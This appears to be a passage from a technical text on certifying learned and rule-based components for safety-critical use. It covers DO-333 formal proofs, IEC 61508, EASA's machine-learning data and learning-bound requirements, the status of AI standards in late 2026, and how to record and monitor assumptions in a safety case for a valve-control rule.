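A program can test some assumptions about noise more rigorously. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives an efficient test for rules that compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, when the inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution and every label is more likely to be right than wrong. Whenever the test accepts a training set, the learner also returns a certificate that its rule is the best available. This guarantee about the result is more useful than confirmation that the noise has the assumed form. But Goel and colleagues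 also prove that testing whether every label is a coin flip takes more than polynomial time, even though learning is trivial in that case because no rule is better than any other.

A log is least useful for checking the last assumption in the table. Once some labels may be wrong, even a few contradictions no longer refute the claim that the valve rule is a conjunction. The tank's wiring diagram might quickly show whether it is.

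## What safety standards ask of proofs and of example data

The owners of a tank can decide for themselves whether a wiring diagram is good enough evidence that the valve rule is a conjunction. But an aircraft maker has to persuade an aviation authority, and a supplier of industrial controls often has to persuade an independent assessor. Published standards describe what these authorities and assessors expect. Since 2011, aviation has had a standard for using proofs in place of certain tests. Most of the documents about learned components are recent, and several are still drafts.

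### Proof in place of testing

DO-178C is the main standard for software on civil aircraft. Its supplement DO-333, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, explains when a developer may use a formal proof to meet an objective that would otherwise call for a review or a test. The American and European authorities accept the supplement as a way of complying with their rules, though it isn't law. Before DO-333 was published, Airbus had used proofs instead of some unit tests on the A380.

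Suppose an aircraft carries the valve advisor, and its engineers have proved that it never recommends open_valve unless high_pressure is in working memory. To get credit for the proof under DO-333, they have to show that:

- their notation has a precise, mathematically defined syntax and meaning;
- their method of analysis is sound;
- they have described and justified every assumption, for example about the range of the data or the computer that will run the program.

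NASA's backpack program would have had trouble with the last of these, because it relied on a firing order that the CLIPS documentation did not justify.

The proof must also hold for the code that runs, so engineers who analysed the source code must show that the compiler preserved the property they proved. They still have to run some tests on the actual computer.

Testers normally measure which parts of the code their tests have run, to find code that no requirement calls for. A proof doesn't run the code, so DO-333 substitutes other checks. The engineers must show that they verified each requirement completely and that the set of requirements is complete. They must also look for unintended flows of data and for code that can never run. For a rule base, showing that the set of requirements is complete is probably the hardest of these checks, for the same reason that gaps were the hardest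 anomaly to detect.

If nobody checks a prover's output by other means, the developer has to qualify the prover, which means producing evidence that it is fit for the job. A separate program that checks each finished proof could replace much of that evidence. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly suggested that an AI tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs.

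### Formalising a medical guideline

Clinical guidelines are also sets of if-then rules, though doctors usually apply them without a computer. In the 2000s a European research project called Protocure tested whether formal methods could improve them. The researchers translated two real guidelines, one on jaundice in newborns and one on type 2 diabetes, into Asbru, a language for medical plans. They then translated the Asbru versions into the logic of KIV, an interactive theorem prover, and used it to try to prove properties of the guidelines.

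The medical guidelines contained ambiguities, omissions and inconsistencies, even though medical experts had already reviewed them. Many of these came to light during translation into a formal language, before anyone attempted a proof, because the translator had to decide what each vague phrase meant. This is good evidence that formalising a guideline improves its text, but much weaker evidence about whether the recommended treatments work, which has to be tested in clinical trials.

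### Artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, and the one most likely to apply to a real valve advisor. It defines four safety integrity levels, of which SIL 4 is the most demanding, and grades software techniques for each. Two entries in the 2010 edition bear on rule-based systems:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
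|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof, for verifying software | no recommendation | recommended | recommended | highly recommended |
| Artificial intelligence, for correcting faults | no recommendation | not recommended | not recommended | not recommended |

The second row covers only programs that use AI to correct faults while a system is running, though people often cite it as a ban on AI. "Not recommended" means that a developer who uses the technique must justify it and get the assessor's agreement. The entry gives no guidance on what would make a learned component acceptable. IEC committees have spent several years preparing a third edition.

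ISO and IEC addressed that question separately in TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can apply existing safety standards in full to the first class. The second class also needs other methods to make up for what those standards lack, and no known methods are sufficient for the third. A small learned decision tree arguably belongs in the first class once training is over, because engineers can read and verify it like any other program. But verifying the tree does not show that the examples it learned from were right. TR 5469 contains no requirements because it is a technical report. The committees that wrote it went on to prepare a specification, TS 22440, that would contain them.

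### EASA's data requirements

The most detailed public guidance on examples is a concept paper that EASA issued in March 2024 for machine-learning systems that assist or work with people. It is not binding, though EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects. Applicants start by defining the operational design domain, the range of conditions the learned component has to handle. For the valve rule, this might specify the gas, the pressures and temperatures, and the kinds of sensor fault. They then have to show that their data are complete, representative and correct for that domain.

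EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing the domain into boxes and counting the examples in each. With 20 bands of pressure, 20 of temperature, and yes/no values for valve_ok and sensor_fault, the valve rule has 1,600 boxes. A log of 16,000 cases averages ten per box, but a box that accounts for one case in 100,000 has an 85 per cent chance of being empty. EASA accepts that such assessments usually need a lot of expert judgement, partly because reliable information about how often each condition occurs is hard to get. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a research project on approving machine learning, offers a grid for choosing among the available methods.

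Representative data are drawn independently from the right distribution, and the PAC guarantee also assumes this. Standard statistical tests can compare the distribution of a single quantity, such as altitude, with the expected one. These tests are not enough for images, because nobody can list all the possible backgrounds. EASA also advises applicants to set the requirements for a test before choosing it, so that they do not pick whichever test their data pass.

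Completeness and representativeness can conflict. EASA allows applicants to fill an empty box by collecting more examples, altering existing ones or simulating new ones. The enriched set covers rare conditions better, but it is no longer a random sample of the cases that will arise in use, and altered copies are not independent of their originals. Applicants can address this by training on the enriched set and measuring the error rate on a separate random sample.

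EASA requires separate test data, and for safety-related applications the test set must not share any data points with the training set. That condition alone does not guarantee independence. If engineers split a second-by-second log by putting alternate entries in the training and test sets, the two sets would have no entries in common but would be nearly identical.

For correctness, EASA lists where errors in data may come from: sensors, reliance on a single source, the removal of supposed outliers, and the people who label the cases. It pays special attention to labels. Applicants must also analyse how much changed data points or wrong labels would alter the learned model. The stability proofs for decision trees address this question, although EASA does not ask for a proof.

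The guidance presents formal methods mainly as a way to test robustness. EASA calls them promising but says that, in the current state of research, they are limited to local checks, which test what happens near a particular input. That is a fair assessment for large neural networks, but for small trees and rule sets, solvers can already check a requirement over every permitted input. EASA also notes that aviation's high safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based AI.

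### Learning bounds as evidence

EASA's paper does more than accept statistical learning bounds, since one of its objectives is that the applicant should provide them. The bound limits the gap between the error measured during development and the error in operation. The paper gives an example based on the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of cases that a family of models can label in every possible way. With m training examples, the gap is below

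√((d ln(2m/d) + ln(1/δ)) / m)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Conjunctions of ten inputs have a VC dimension of 10. For δ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, the formula limits the gap to 9 percentage points. Reducing that to one point takes about 1.3 million examples, compared with 77,957 for the bound that simply counts the possible conjunctions.

For a neural network with a VC dimension of a million, ten million examples give a bound of 55 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful. A bound of one point would require about 124 billion examples. EASA's main reservation is therefore that, for large models, these bounds are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of data.

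Its interim answer is to use the test set to calculate a bound that does not depend on the model's complexity. By Hoeffding's inequality, 23,026 random test cases are enough to limit the gap to one percentage point with 99 per cent confidence, but the applicant needs these cases in addition to the training data. If the engineers change the model after seeing the results, they may also need a new test set, because the old one will have influenced the choice of model.

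In either case, EASA treats complete and representative data as a prerequisite for the bound. It also expects applicants to check the bound against the test results and to use the measured performance in the safety assessment. The bound is only one item of evidence among many, and a gap of one percentage point is far larger than the failure rates allowed for critical aircraft systems. EASA's proposed rules would initially limit how critical a learned component may be.

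### What is in force in late 2026

Those rules are still at an early stage. In November 2025 EASA published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation.

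The industry standard is not finished either. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are jointly writing ARP6983/ED-324, on developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a target date of June 2026. In December 2026, the web page of EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the group responsible, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027.

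ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers safety and AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it must set safety requirements for their datasets, analyse how shortcomings in the data could lead to harm, and verify properties such as completeness, representativeness and accuracy. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a provisional form of standard that ISO must eventually convert or withdraw.

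| Document | Applies to | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DO-333 | Proofs about aircraft software | Published 2011, accepted by authorities |
| IEC 61508, second edition | Industrial safety systems | Published 2010 |
| TR 5469 | AI in safety functions | Published 2024, no requirements |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published 2024, voluntary |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Machine learning in aviation | Published 2024, not binding |
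| EASA concept paper, Issue 3 | Adds symbolic AI | Proposed; comments closed August 2026 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposed |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Machine learning in aircraft systems | Draft |

The proposed third issue of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) released in June, matters most for expert systems because it would extend the guidance to symbolic AI, among other techniques. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, gives the agency's definition of logic- and knowledge-based AI, which includes expert systems, inference engines and inductive logic programming. According to an unofficial summary, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA separates such systems from traditional programs in which people write every rule into the code. If so, the valve advisor might come under ordinary software standards when written in BASIC and under the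 new guidance when written in CLIPS, even with the same three rules. This distinction makes some sense, because the backpack program showed how much an engine can add to its rules.

### Recording an assumption in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for such an argument. Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has different symbols for claims, evidence and assumptions. An assumption in this notation is a statement that the argument relies on without support. If engineers have evidence for part of an assumption, they should make that part a claim and attach the evidence to it.

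Suppose a plant wants to use a learned valve rule. Its safety case might contain these entries:

- **Claim:** the rule gives wrong advice in at most 1 per cent of cases at this plant.
- **Evidence:** an expert labelled 300 cases, drawn at random from the past six months, and the rule was right every time. This supports the claim with 95 per cent confidence for those six months.
- **Assumption:** conditions will stay as they were.
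- **First monitor:** sensor faults occurred in 2 per cent of cases. The plant handles 500 cases a month, so it expects about ten, and 20 or more in a month counts as a warning.
- **Second monitor:** the expert labels 30 random cases each month, and two or more errors by the rule count as a warning.
- **Response:** after a warning, the operators stop using the rule until the safety engineer has found the cause.

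If sensor faults stay at 2 per cent and occur independently, the first monitor raises a false alarm about once in 300 months. If the fault rate doubles, the monitor has a slightly better than even chance of giving a warning in any given month. It would give no warning if the owners filled the tank with a different gas.

The second monitor covers that case. If the rule's error rate rises to 10 per cent, the expert has an 82 per cent chance of finding at least two errors in the first month. But by the end of that month the rule will have produced about 50 wrong recommendations. Monitoring can therefore support an assumption only where people can catch or survive the first errors. If opening the valve wrongly even once could kill someone, the plant needs a safeguard that works even when the assumption is false, such as a separate device that blocks the valve.

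EASA's proposal has similar requirements. In Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. The proposal would not allow a certified system to keep learning in service. Engineers would retrain it offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change, which would give them a chance to repeat their proofs and tests.

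### The paperwork objection

Critics of safety cases fear that companies will produce the documents without thinking through the dangers. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although the type had recently been given a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the danger, which careful work would probably have revealed. They had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the work as documenting its safety.

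Data requirements can be treated the same way. A company can easily claim that "the training data are representative of the operational domain" and attach dozens of charts without having looked for conditions the data are missing. The people who write the argument usually want the system approved, so they tend to collect evidence in its favour.

Haddon-Cave recommended making safety cases shorter and easier to understand, and having people who know the system write them, rather than abolishing them. The entries for the valve rule suggest also stating each assumption precisely enough that operators can tell if it becomes false. For example, "fewer than 20 sensor faults a month" can fail on a particular day, and the operators then have to act. An independent reviewer can also ask who receives the warning and whether that person has the authority to switch the rule off.

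This is a good reply when the assumption concerns something the plant records. It is weaker when an unrecorded input might matter, because nobody can set a threshold for an unmeasured quantity. The monthly labelling may reveal such an input through its effects, but only if the expert examines the tank itself instead of relying on the same log as the rule.
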